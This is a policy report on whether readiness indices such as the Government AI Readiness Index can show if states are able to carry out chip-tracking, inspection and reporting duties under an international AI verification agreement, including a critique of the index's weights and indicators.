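# Readiness indices as a test of whether a state can meet the duties of an AI agreement

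## What readiness indices are and how an AI agreement could use them

An international agreement on advanced AI would set limits or conditions on its development and require each member state to apply them at home. Members would also want verification, a process by which others check that a party is keeping to the agreement. Every state would have to help with verification through tasks such as finding large stocks of AI chips, making their operators report and admitting inspectors. A government can sign in good faith and then discover that it cannot do this work, for example because it has no register of data centres, no law that lets it demand a report, or no official who can tell whether a report is true.

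Many governments already struggle with simpler tasks. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in November 2026 that many countries lack the capacity to test AI models developed elsewhere or to prepare for incidents like cybersecurity breaches. He cited World Development Report 2026 figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

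A readiness index scores how prepared a state is for a task by combining many indicators, which are single measured items such as whether the government has published a national AI strategy. It is one way to estimate in advance which states can meet their duties under an AI agreement. Similar instruments exist in neighbouring fields. The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, publishes the Global Cybersecurity Index. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers national nuclear authorities self-assessment and advisory tools, which serve a similar purpose but do not rank states. How useful these instruments are as models for an AI agreement depends on whether a good result reflects working capacity or only laws, strategies and offices that exist formally but do not perform their function.

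### Building an index

Statisticians call a score of this kind a composite indicator. The standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the European Commission's research centre and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The builder defines the concept, chooses indicators, collects data, decides how to handle gaps, puts the data on one scale, weights them and adds them up. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* warns that defining the concept and choosing the indicators may take up to two-thirds of a builder's time. It also advises builders to aim for at least 65 per cent data coverage for each country, so a score can meet the guideline with a third of its inputs missing or estimated.

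Take three invented states and three indicators.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant laws and strategies adopted (of 10) | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Government services available online | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Trained data-centre inspectors | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| The three values rescaled to 0–1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Score out of 100, equal weights | 67 | 47 | 33 |

Laws, percentages and inspectors can't be added together, so the builder rescales each row. The usual method, min-max, subtracts the row's lowest value from each value and divides by the row's range. State B's value for online services becomes (60 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.4. A state's score is the average of its three rescaled values, times 100.

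State A ranks first even though it has no inspectors to send to a data centre. The OECD handbook calls this compensation, meaning that in a weighted average a surplus on one indicator offsets a deficit on another. If inspectors had 60 per cent of the weight and the other two indicators 20 per cent each, the order would reverse, with C on 60, B on 48 and A on 40. Under a geometric mean, which multiplies the three values and takes the cube root, A and C would both score zero and B would lead with 46. Three defensible methods thus produce three different winners from the same data. The handbook describes weights as value judgements, whichever technique produces them.

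Under min-max scaling, a state's score also depends on the other states' results, which matters more for a treaty than for a league table. State C gets zero for its two laws because no other state has fewer. If a fourth state with no such laws joined, C's score would go up although nothing in C had changed. An agreement that attached legal consequences to a score would do better to use another method in the handbook, which measures each state's distance from a fixed reference point such as a target.

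Even the declared weights can mislead readers about how much each measure affects the total. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each worth a third. Suppose the three measures have equal variance, teaching and administration have a correlation of ρ, and publications are uncorrelated with either. The squared correlation of the total with publications is then 1/(3 + 2ρ), and with teaching it is (1 + ρ)²/(3 + 2ρ). At ρ = 0.7 these are 0.23 and 0.66, so teaching has nearly three times the influence of publications despite their equal weights. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the UN's Human Development Index, and found that declared and actual importance often differed widely. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights could have produced the importance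 that the developers stated.

An AI readiness index could easily have this fault. Published strategies, online services and skilled workforces plausibly rise with national income, but a small inspection office does not necessarily grow with it. The European Commission guide tells index builders to check whether a score tracks GDP and whether any indicator's correlation with the total is below −0.3. In the invented example, the correlation between inspectors and the total score is −0.99.

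Indices are still useful because they are easier to read than a long list of separate measures and they draw political attention to a subject, which is the main case for them in the OECD handbook. The handbook also warns that they can disguise serious failings in some dimensions. That drawback matters a great deal here because a state's tasks under verification depend on one another. For example, an excellent reporting law does not make up for having no staff to read the reports.

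### Four ways of assessing a state

The quality of an index depends on the information behind it, and two of the four main ways to gather that information are desk research and self-assessment. In desk research, analysts read published laws, statistics and government websites. This is cheap, needs nobody's permission and can cover almost every country, but it captures only what governments and others have documented. In self-assessment, a state answers questions about its own capacity, with or without supporting documents. Officials know things about staffing and procedure that outsiders can't look up, but they also have an interest in the result.

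In a peer review, outside experts visit at the state's request. They can ask an official to demonstrate how the office handles a late or suspicious report, which is not possible with a questionnaire, but the government decides whether to invite them. Inspectors, by contrast, have a right of access under an agreement and use it to check compliance. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to those of an elevator company, and observed that a sign saying the owner had inspected the elevator might be less credible. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) cite the remark in *International Governance of Civilian AI* to support outside monitoring. A right to inspect normally begins when a state joins, so rating applicants beforehand requires either the weaker methods or persuading them to allow inspections early.

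All four can bear on a state's capacity to perform a duty, which is separate from its willingness to do so. A declaration may be missing because a state with an excellent regulator chose to hide a computing cluster, or because a state eager to comply has no regulator, and the two cases call for opposite responses. In practice, incapacity and unwillingness are hard to distinguish, because a government that dislikes an agreement can leave the responsible office without a budget, and after a few years the state will be unable to comply as a result of that choice.

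An institution can also exist without performing well. Gill's figures show how many incident response teams there are, but not how quickly any of them responds. Most desk research has this limit because founding statutes are public, but records of an institution's work often are not. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, tries to overcome this limit by assessing whether authorities carry out regulations, as well as whether the regulations exist.

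### What an agreement could do with a score

The most demanding use of a readiness index is as a condition of entry. Suppose an agreement admitted every state that scored at least 50 on the invented index. State A would be admitted even though it has no inspectors, while State C, which has forty, would be excluded. If a member is overrated, chips can sit unrecorded in its territory while everyone else treats that territory as covered. Underrating a state shuts out a willing government and leaves its data centres outside the reporting system. If trade privileges depend on membership, its companies suffer as well.

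An agreement could instead admit every state and grade duties by readiness. A state with little hardware and few staff might file a short annual declaration, while one with a large regulator might keep detailed chip accounts and host regular inspections. A score that is too high gives a state tasks it cannot perform. Its reports arrive late or contain errors, and other members may mistake incompetence for cheating. A score that is too low gives light duties to a state that could bear heavier ones, possibly one with a good deal of hardware. Because low scores bring lighter duties, any government that dislikes oversight also has a reason to look weak.

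Errors do the least harm when the score only directs assistance. Money may go to the wrong ministry, or a state in need may have to wait, but donors can correct the mistake in the next round. But a total is a poor guide for donors. State A's 67 doesn't show the one thing it lacks, so donors would have to go back to the separate indicators. In aviation, an audit has been used to direct help to a particular safety concern. Trager and colleagues report that after the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff in giving training on site. Other training took place in France, Britain and Singapore.

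### The proposal to certify jurisdictions

The clearest example of an AI regime that would have to rate states is the one Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. They want states to create an International AI Organization, which would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or AI projects, for compliance with minimum standards on civilian AI. To be certified, a state would need to have adopted the standards in law, including licences for large models, their developers and large data centres, and be able to enforce them reliably. Assessors would probably check whether the state's regulatory system achieves a defined set of outcomes, as FATF does with its own eleven outcomes.

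Because the organisation would have no police powers, participating states would enforce its decisions by refusing imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The models are existing arrangements in aviation, shipping and finance. ICAO audits how governments oversee aviation, and if the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The International Maritime Organization also audits states, and ports may detain or turn away ships from non-compliant states. FATF places jurisdictions with weak controls on its black and grey lists.

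Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring states to impose the trade restrictions in order to be certified. Ordinarily each state hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing a violator. Under this rule punishment is the default, and a state would need political effort to avoid it. They concede that this stronger version would be harder to launch, and that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakened it. But Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan, suggest starting with perhaps just a few major players.

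Under the plan, the organisation could monitor firms on behalf of small or poor states, leaving each state responsible only for enforcement, such as legal penalties. A rating of such a state would need to measure whether its courts and officials could act on the organisation's findings. An index that deducted points for a shortage of domestic AI talent would mark the state down for lacking specialists it did not need.

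The proposal is weaker for the states that would score highest. Trager and colleagues leave oversight of the most advanced firms to those firms' own governments, to keep commercial and technical secrets from leaking through an international body. Those governments, especially the American and Chinese, could pass almost any test of capacity. Other members would want to know whether they are willing to restrain their own companies, which a readiness score does not measure.

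### International talks in late 2026

No international agreement of this kind is in force. The nearest recent text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier (the most advanced) models and to sharing information about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), no shared risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc initially counted six signatory countries, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, and by 23 November Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government.

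The declaration leaves it to "competent national authorities" to establish or recognise safety standards and oversee compliance with them. The nine governments on the Dutch list include Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. The declaration has no procedure for checking whether any of them has such an authority, or how competent it is.

The UN is working on a broader scheme. In September Secretary-General António Guterres dismissed voluntary pauses in AI development that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and called for independent,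 credible oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Gill has described the framework more modestly, saying "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" but something countries can use to build their own safety infrastructure. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be in office for most of the year he gave member states.

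Neither the Paris Call nor the list of elements that Guterres gave in Bridgetown includes a readiness score. Assistance could be the first purpose for which one is wanted. Guterres's list, in the UN's account carried by allAfrica (2026), includes support so that every country can put the measures into practice, and he has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which would need some basis for choosing whom to help first. Macron told the summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call. This resembles the trade sanction in the certification plan, but a state could agree to the principles without demonstrating any capacity to carry them out, so its agreement would be evidence of willingness at most.

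## What verification would require of a member state

A handful of published designs are the best guide to what an AI agreement would require of a government. The most detailed is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, and the treaty would halt progress towards such AI. It would ban any training run (the computation that creates a model) above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic involved.

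Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their draft is still useful because a milder agreement would need many of the same deadlines and procedures. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a US-Chinese deal under which each side could keep training large models as long as it declared the runs in advance and accepted monitoring. Even this deal would need national laws obliging AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records.

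*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Verifiers must check that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and that nobody is using chips without declaring it, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Governments probably matter most for the second task, since they have customs records, police and courts that outsiders lack.

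*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an earlier survey by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they need. A rival state can use five of them on its own, including satellite images and customs data. Three are inspections, which need the consent of the state under suspicion, and two depend on rules about chip design. The survey is about detecting violations, so it treats the inspected government mainly as the party that grants or refuses access.

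The eight duties below are a synthesis of these works, none of which lists a government's duties one by one. Most of the deadlines and procedures come from the MIRI draft, which describes its numbers as guesses. The staffing needs and the signs of good performance are largely inferences from those procedures.

### Finding, counting and following the chips

A government has to locate large data centres, and how hard that is depends on the definition of "large". Scher and colleagues set the limit at the computing power of 16 H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips. A set of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. Baker and colleagues consider only the use of thousands of chips over several months. A low limit guards against a developer who splits one training run among many small sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, assume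 that splitting runs this way will become practical with little loss of efficiency.

The size of a computing site also determines who can find it. According to Scher and colleagues, satellites can identify sites of 10,000 H100s or more by their footprint, heat and electrical substations. Satellites are some help in finding sites of 1,000 H100s and no help with sites of 100. Yet 100 H100s could reach the limit for a banned training run in 117 days. The host government has to do much of the searching for sites that small, using mandatory reporting, chip sellers' records, interviews with technicians and, where it suspects concealment, the police. It needs the power to demand sales and electricity data and to enter premises, and it needs analysts who can compare the results. An outsider can judge the search by compiling a separate list of sites and counting how many the government had already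 found.

The draft is inconsistent about how long this should take. Article V gives each state 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. In an appendix, authorities are expected to have found clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but they have two years to find the rest. A government that followed the appendix's schedule would breach Article V for about twenty months. A fair measure of performance would have to distinguish between large and small clusters.

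Once it has found the chips, the state must keep an inventory of them. The MIRI draft calls for a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnections, updated at least every 90 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit declared sites and look for a random sample of the chips that should be there. MIRI's *Summary* of that work, from March 2026, notes that such visits could start almost immediately with current technology. The paper and its summary both recommend tracking chips rather than buildings, because only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres are likely to hold AI chips.

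A small sample is enough. If 1 per cent of the chips in a long register are missing, a random check of 300 will find at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The check won't reveal chips that the operator never registered, so inspectors also need to pick machines on the floor and look them up in the register. The state's part is mostly clerical. The state needs a legal right to demand serial numbers, a database, and staff who visit sites often enough to keep it accurate.

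A count goes out of date as soon as chips move, so a state also has to record imports, exports and disposals. The MIRI draft requires the state to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, even within its own borders, and wait for the international body to approve it. A broken chip counts as a working one until the body certifies its destruction, since someone might repair it. The state therefore needs customs officers who can recognise an AI chip and hold a shipment, and a law that makes sellers and scrap dealers keep records. The customs service also has to share data with the register's operator, which may be a different ministry.

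If a state's chip accounting works, its opening stock plus imports and production, minus exports and destroyed chips, should equal its closing stock. Nuclear accountants use a similar check for uranium. An outsider can also compare the state's recorded imports with its suppliers' recorded exports. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in chip imports beyond what the declared data centres need, though a state could evade this check by making chips at home or using older ones. Present controls leave a lot of room for error, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

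### Reports, inspectors and secrets

A register shows where chips are but not how they are being used, so the state must also compel operators to report their use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, describes an arrangement in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would check that notice before granting access. The MIRI draft requires a report for any training run above 10²² FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about a week. The report must include the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation.

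The state needs a statute that covers foreign-owned operators and cloud customers as well as domestic companies, with penalties large enough to matter to a firm that spends billions on hardware. It also needs a regulator with engineers who can tell whether a log is plausible. The best outward signs that the regulator is working are queries to operators, corrected filings and fines for late ones. If every operator files on time and the regulator never asks a question, quite possibly nobody is reading the reports. Even a diligent regulator would not be enough to assure other members, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight.

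The state therefore has to admit inspectors. The MIRI draft gives them continuous access to declared sites and allows challenge inspections in response to a specific suspicion. The host has 24 hours to open the site and may face up to 20 challenge inspections a year. Wasil and colleagues report a figure of 18 inspections a year under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. In early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

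Twenty-four hours is little time for an unprepared government to admit inspectors. Officials need standing authority to take foreigners into private buildings, because a new court case could take up the whole period. They also need a visa office staffed at weekends, escorts who know the site, and a list of inspectors already approved by the government. An outsider can measure the hours between request and entry, and an unannounced exercise gives better evidence than a visit expected for months.

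Inspectors and regulators learn things that companies and armies want to keep secret, so the state must protect confidential information. Daley warns that a government that fears spying may restrict access, which makes others doubt its compliance and demand more access. As a partial remedy, Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected party can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities apart from sensitive military equipment, which would make later inspections less risky.

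Much of the work of protecting confidential information is ordinary information security, including vetted staff, separate storage, logs of who opened which file, and criminal penalties for leaks. This duty is the hardest of the eight to judge from outside, because keeping a secret successfully produces no visible evidence. An auditor can examine the access logs and check whether companies hand over sensitive records or fight each request in court. Refusals to inspectors also need to be recorded, since a government can easily use confidentiality as an excuse. A refusal is more credible if the government offers another way to answer the same question, such as showing an inspector a building's power use instead of its interior.

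### Discrepancies and incidents

Even honest records will sometimes disagree, and the state must investigate when they do. Suppose a register lists 4,000 H100s at one company and the manufacturer's sales records show 4,600. The gap may be a clerical error, an unreported resale or a hidden cluster. At the speeds assumed in the MIRI draft, 600 H100s could complete a banned training run in under three weeks, so a three-month inquiry is of little use. The draft gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge another member's concern and five days to clarify it, compared with ten days for clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

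To meet such a deadline, a government needs investigators who already have the power to question staff, seize records and search a warehouse, and who can get an answer from customs within a day. It also has to protect whistleblowers. The MIRI draft bars retaliation against them and cancels contract terms that would silence them. A file of closed cases with dates and causes, including some where a state agency or a well-connected company was at fault, would be good evidence of performance. Other members will still worry that a government is covering up its own project, so Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China each run a separate verification effort.

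The state must report some incidents promptly, without waiting for another member to ask. In the MIRI draft, a government that discovers a training run above the agreed limits must halt it and tell the international body. The theft of chips or of a powerful model would plausibly require a report too. Daley observes that if a regime detects a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model, members learn what happened but get no warning.

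To report incidents quickly, a state needs a law requiring operators to alert the government within hours. It also needs someone on call at night who is allowed to notify foreigners without first getting the consent of several ministers. An outsider can measure the delay between an operator discovering a problem and the international body hearing of it. A state that has reported nothing may have had no incidents, so it also helps to count the incidents that journalists, researchers or other governments made public first.

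### What others could do instead

Other states' satellites and intelligence services can find the biggest sites and expose an incomplete declaration. They are much less useful for learning what a chip is computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that other states cannot reliably get such detailed knowledge without the inspected state's cooperation.

Hardware may eventually provide information that inspectors must now collect on site. A chip can estimate its location from how long signals take to travel between it and several distant servers. Devices on network cables can record the traffic between chips for comparison with the declared work. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and deploy devices outside the chip after as little as several months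 of focused work, while new features inside chips would take years to spread. The UN board found wider disagreement among experts about what hardware could do for verification between rival states. Their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

Governments would still have to find existing chips before technicians could retrofit them with devices. Scher and Thiergart make the same point, and count on self-reporting, intelligence work and whistleblowers to locate the chips. In the early years, an agreement would have to rely heavily on people and paperwork. Baker and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this approach. They include whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six layers of verification, partly because these three need little preparation. Harack and colleagues doubt that methods based on personnel are reliable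 enough to verify an agreement on their own.

An international body could take over much of the expert work, as in the certification plan. It could count chips, read activity logs and maintain a common register. But even a small government would still have to pass the reporting law, fine companies that ignored it, stop containers at the port and get locked buildings opened, because an outside body is least likely to have those powers.

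### How duties depend on a state's role

A state that hosts large data centres has the widest range of duties. It must find the sites, keep the register, read operators' reports and receive inspectors, perhaps permanently. The UN board warns that developers can rent computing power in another jurisdiction to escape controls at home, so a host may be responsible for a training run whose developer, staff and data are all in other countries.

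A state that makes chips has fewer places to watch. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate the most advanced AI chips. The MIRI draft would have monitors follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to its installation in a declared site, and would stop production at any plant where they could not. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check a plant's declared output against its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print the circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so an assessment limited to UN members would miss the most important producer. Scher and colleagues propose an arrangement for Taiwan like the one that lets nuclear inspectors work there even though it is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

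A trading state can have almost no AI chips in use and still be a serious weak point. Its data-centre register may be perfect while thousands of chips pass through its warehouses to an unknown buyer. Verification there depends on customs work, the power to identify the real owner behind a shell company, and checks after delivery. The United States already checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and afterwards. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends using export controls to test methods that a wider AI agreement could use later.

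A state with frontier developers has to understand training runs, protect unusually valuable secrets and hear about incidents quickly. Under the MIRI draft, it would also need an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish forbidden research. Most milder agreements would not require this. The developer's home state and the state that hosts its chips need to exchange information. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country with an employee in a second who operates chips in a third. If the three governments do not compare records, each may believe another is responsible.

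States with none of these roles would have light duties, but the number of such states depends on the reporting threshold. Many countries could truthfully declare that they have nothing to report if the threshold were thousands of chips, but a single university or telephone company could put its country over a threshold of 16 H100s. A government would have to check before declaring that it has nothing to report. It would also need a reporting law that applies when the first cluster arrives, customs officers who would notice the delivery, a contact point that answers within 36 hours and a way to let inspectors in. A handful of officials who also have other jobs might be enough to do this work.

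### Observable proof of performance

The table pairs each duty with evidence that an outsider could collect. The time limits come from Scher and colleagues, and the random chip checks come from Scher and Thiergart. The other proofs and the last column are mainly this report's synthesis. Many states have several roles at once and must meet the duties of each.

| Duty | Observable proof that the state performs it | Heaviest for |
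|---|---|---|
| Locate large data centres | A separate search finds few sites missing from the state's list, with large and small clusters counted apart | Hosts of data centres |
| Keep an inventory of AI chips | Random checks match the register in both directions; updates arrive at least every 90 days | Hosts of data centres |
| Record imports, exports and disposals | Stocks balance, trading partners' records agree, and scrapped chips have destruction certificates | Chipmakers and trading states |
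| Compel operators to report | Known operators file; the regulator queries errors and penalises late reports | Hosts and states with frontier developers |
| Admit inspectors | Inspectors enter within 24 hours of a challenge, including in unannounced exercises | Hosts and chipmakers |
| Protect confidential information | Access logs pass an outside audit; refusals come with another way to answer the question | States with frontier developers, and chipmakers |
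| Investigate discrepancies | The state acknowledges concerns within 36 hours and clarifies them within five days; closed cases show causes and remedies | Hosts and trading states |
| Report incidents promptly | Dated records show a short gap between discovery and notice; few incidents surface elsewhere first | Hosts and states with frontier developers |

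## What the Government AI Readiness Index measures

Until 2025, the Government AI Readiness Index rated how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For the eighth edition, Oxford Insights changed it to rate how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". The new measure covers schools, hospitals and private industry as well as government offices, and includes the harm that AI may do. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) measure this by scoring 195 countries on 69 indicators, which they group into 14 dimensions and then into six pillars.

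The pillars follow a theory of how governments get good results from AI. A government with policy capacity decides what it wants from the technology, protects the public through governance, and secures the AI infrastructure that everyone else relies on. These steps support public sector adoption and the development and diffusion of AI in the wider economy, while resilience helps society cope with the consequences. The United States ranks first with 88.36 out of 100, ahead of France and the United Kingdom, and Guinea-Bissau ranks last.

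### Sources, weights and missing data

The main report gives every country's score on each pillar but does not list the 69 indicators, the weights or a rule for missing data. A reader can still work out the pillar weights from the totals. The pillar scores reproduce 14 of the 16 country totals in the text to within a hundredth of a point if the weights are 10 per cent each for Policy Capacity and Resilience, 15 per cent each for Governance and Public Sector Adoption, and 25 per cent each for AI Infrastructure and for Development and Diffusion. Half of a country's total therefore seems to depend on its computing infrastructure and AI industry, and only a tenth on the pillar that covers AI risks.

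More is known about the previous edition. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, the 2024 index had 40 indicators in three pillars and used equal weights throughout. It combined desk research with other organisations' data, including the UN's survey of online government and a World Economic Forum survey of executives. Its security data came from the ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index, so two of the three models examined here are not fully independent. Its compute data came from the Top500 list of supercomputers, which owners join voluntarily, so a cluster that somebody wanted to hide would not be on it. The closest the index came to measuring enforcement was probably its use of the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which summarise perceptions of matters like the rule of law across a whole state.

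The 2024 edition excluded seven countries, among them North Korea, Monaco and Tuvalu, because they had data for fewer than half of the indicators. It filled most other gaps with the average for countries in the same region and income band. The 2025 edition ranks all seven, and some of their scores are odd. North Korea gets 33.77 for Development and Diffusion, which is more than Slovakia (31.39) or Uruguay (31.19). Tuvalu, with a population of about 10,000, gets 25.00, which is more than Costa Rica. Estimated data are a likelier explanation than a strong AI industry in either country. An agreement could not accept such estimates for a secretive state, because they are calculated from other countries' data.

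### The pillars and the verification duties

The table compares each pillar, as Iida and colleagues define it, with the duties that verification would impose on a member state. It uses the inferred weights.

| Pillar and weight | What it captures | Nearest verification duty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity (10%) | A national AI policy, resources for it, international cooperation | None directly, though a policy may pay for a regulator | Whether any office carries the policy out |
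| AI Infrastructure (25%) | Compute, supporting technology, accessible and secure data | Locate data centres; keep an inventory of chips | Owners, sites, serial numbers and transfers |
| Governance (15%) | Principles for AI, public-sector practice, conditions for regulatory compliance | Compel operators to report | Power to demand records; audits and fines |
| Public Sector Adoption (15%) | Digital policy, trials of AI, online government services | Run a register and a reporting system | Customs officers and site visits |
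| Development and Diffusion (25%) | AI companies, research, skills, use by business | Find technical staff | Whether the government employs any of them |
| Resilience (10%) | Handling of social and economic effects; monitoring of safety and security risks | Report incidents; investigate discrepancies | Deadlines, investigators and closed cases |

Three duties have no counterpart in these definitions: recording chip imports and exports, admitting inspectors, and protecting the secrets that inspectors learn.

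The AI Infrastructure pillar helps to show which countries host a lot of compute and would therefore have the most to declare. The amount of compute in a country determines how much work its officials would have, but not whether they can do it. The United Arab Emirates has the fifth-highest infrastructure score, 73.77, and in 2025 the US government approved exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to companies there. Each shipment would add to the register that the state had to keep. The UAE's score for Resilience is 43.15, about the same as Nigeria's.

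India is a similar case. Its government set out to acquire 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and has acquired 38,000. Iida and colleagues treat this as progress, and for Indian researchers it surely is. Under an AI agreement, it would also mean recording and checking 38,000 serial numbers. Because infrastructure and industry make up half of the total score, a country can rise in the ranking by importing chips faster than its officials could keep track of them.

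The pillar also does not measure chip production. Taiwan, home of TSMC, scores 57.03 for AI Infrastructure, only slightly more than Slovakia's 55.80. The pillar is defined in terms of the computing power that people in a country can use, so a factory that supplies the rest of the world may add little to the score.

Of the index's measures, Governance comes closest to measuring a state's power to make operators report, but a state can score well on it before any rules have been enforced. Iida and colleagues attribute the European Union's strength in governance, policy capacity and resilience to its AI laws, which were only gradually coming into force. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, after the index came out. South Korea scored 90.73 for Governance before its main AI law took effect in January 2026. Vietnam, which was still drafting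 an AI law, scored 88.05, above the United States at 82.50.

A statute still matters because a regulator without legal power cannot compel anyone. But most of these laws deal with subjects such as manipulation, transparency and copyright, and an operator could obey them all without telling the government how many chips it owns. The closest match in the index's review of 2025 is California's SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to monitor and disclose risks and strengthens protection for whistleblowers. However, it is the law of one American state, and its fines are capped at $1 million, a small sum for a frontier developer.

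The most telling evidence on Resilience comes from Sub-Saharan Africa. Iida and colleagues found that 29 countries in the region had AI strategies or were preparing them. Thirteen commit in their strategies to monitoring AI risks, but only four detail how to assess those risks, and even those four may have nobody to do it. Kenya is the only country in the region that belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it ranks 18th in the world for Resilience, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. Its membership gives foreign officials someone to contact about an incident, but they still would not know how quickly they would get an answer.

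The Public Sector Adoption pillar is more useful for this test than its name suggests, because it reflects some evidence that a government can deliver services, though these differ from the duties of an AI agreement. Estonia scores 99.63 on it, and a government that runs online services citizens use every day could probably run a chip register too.

### Policy Capacity and published plans

Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom have perfect scores for Policy Capacity. Iran and Germany both score 84.5, and Switzerland and Libya both score 39.

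The pillar's definition covers a clear national vision for AI, the ability to design and carry out policies, committed resources, and international cooperation. All but three of the 195 scores are whole or half numbers, and large groups of countries share the same value. This suggests a short checklist of documents and commitments, since measuring how well governments perform would almost certainly not produce that pattern. According to UCLA, the 2024 edition scored its "Vision" dimension from two international catalogues of AI policies. In the country chapters of the 2025 edition, the evidence for good policy capacity consists largely of new strategies, action plans and stated intentions to cooperate. Nigeria, for example, ranked highly because of detailed policy documents, more investment in its AI sector and a stated wish for more international collaboration.

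This reading makes Switzerland's score of 39 less surprising. The country ranks 26th overall and scores 89.20 for Governance, so its officials evidently have some capacity to govern. A government that handles AI through existing laws and general digital plans would lose points on a checklist that includes a dedicated AI strategy.

Türkiye shows the opposite problem. It scores 77 for Policy Capacity, although Iida and colleagues themselves write that commitments in its national strategy from several years ago "remain unfulfilled". The strategy is close to a paper institution, since it exists but at least part of it does not work. The score stayed high perhaps because no indicator captured the unfulfilled commitments.

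Strategies are also becoming less informative as more governments publish them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that formal AI strategies were spreading, particularly among lower-income economies, while large-scale compute remained concentrated in a few countries. A small ministry can write a strategy in a year with help from consultants, but training engineers who can read a data centre's logs takes much longer.

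Nigeria, ranked 70th, and Slovakia, ranked 73rd, show how much the documents can affect a country's overall position. The means below are unweighted.

| | Nigeria | Slovakia |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 80.50 | 19.00 |
| AI Infrastructure | 39.10 | 55.80 |
| Governance | 78.13 | 72.50 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 47.46 | 62.12 |
| Development and Diffusion | 39.45 | 31.39 |
| Resilience | 42.66 | 46.62 |
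| Mean of all six pillars | 54.6 | 47.9 |
| Mean without Policy Capacity | 49.4 | 53.7 |

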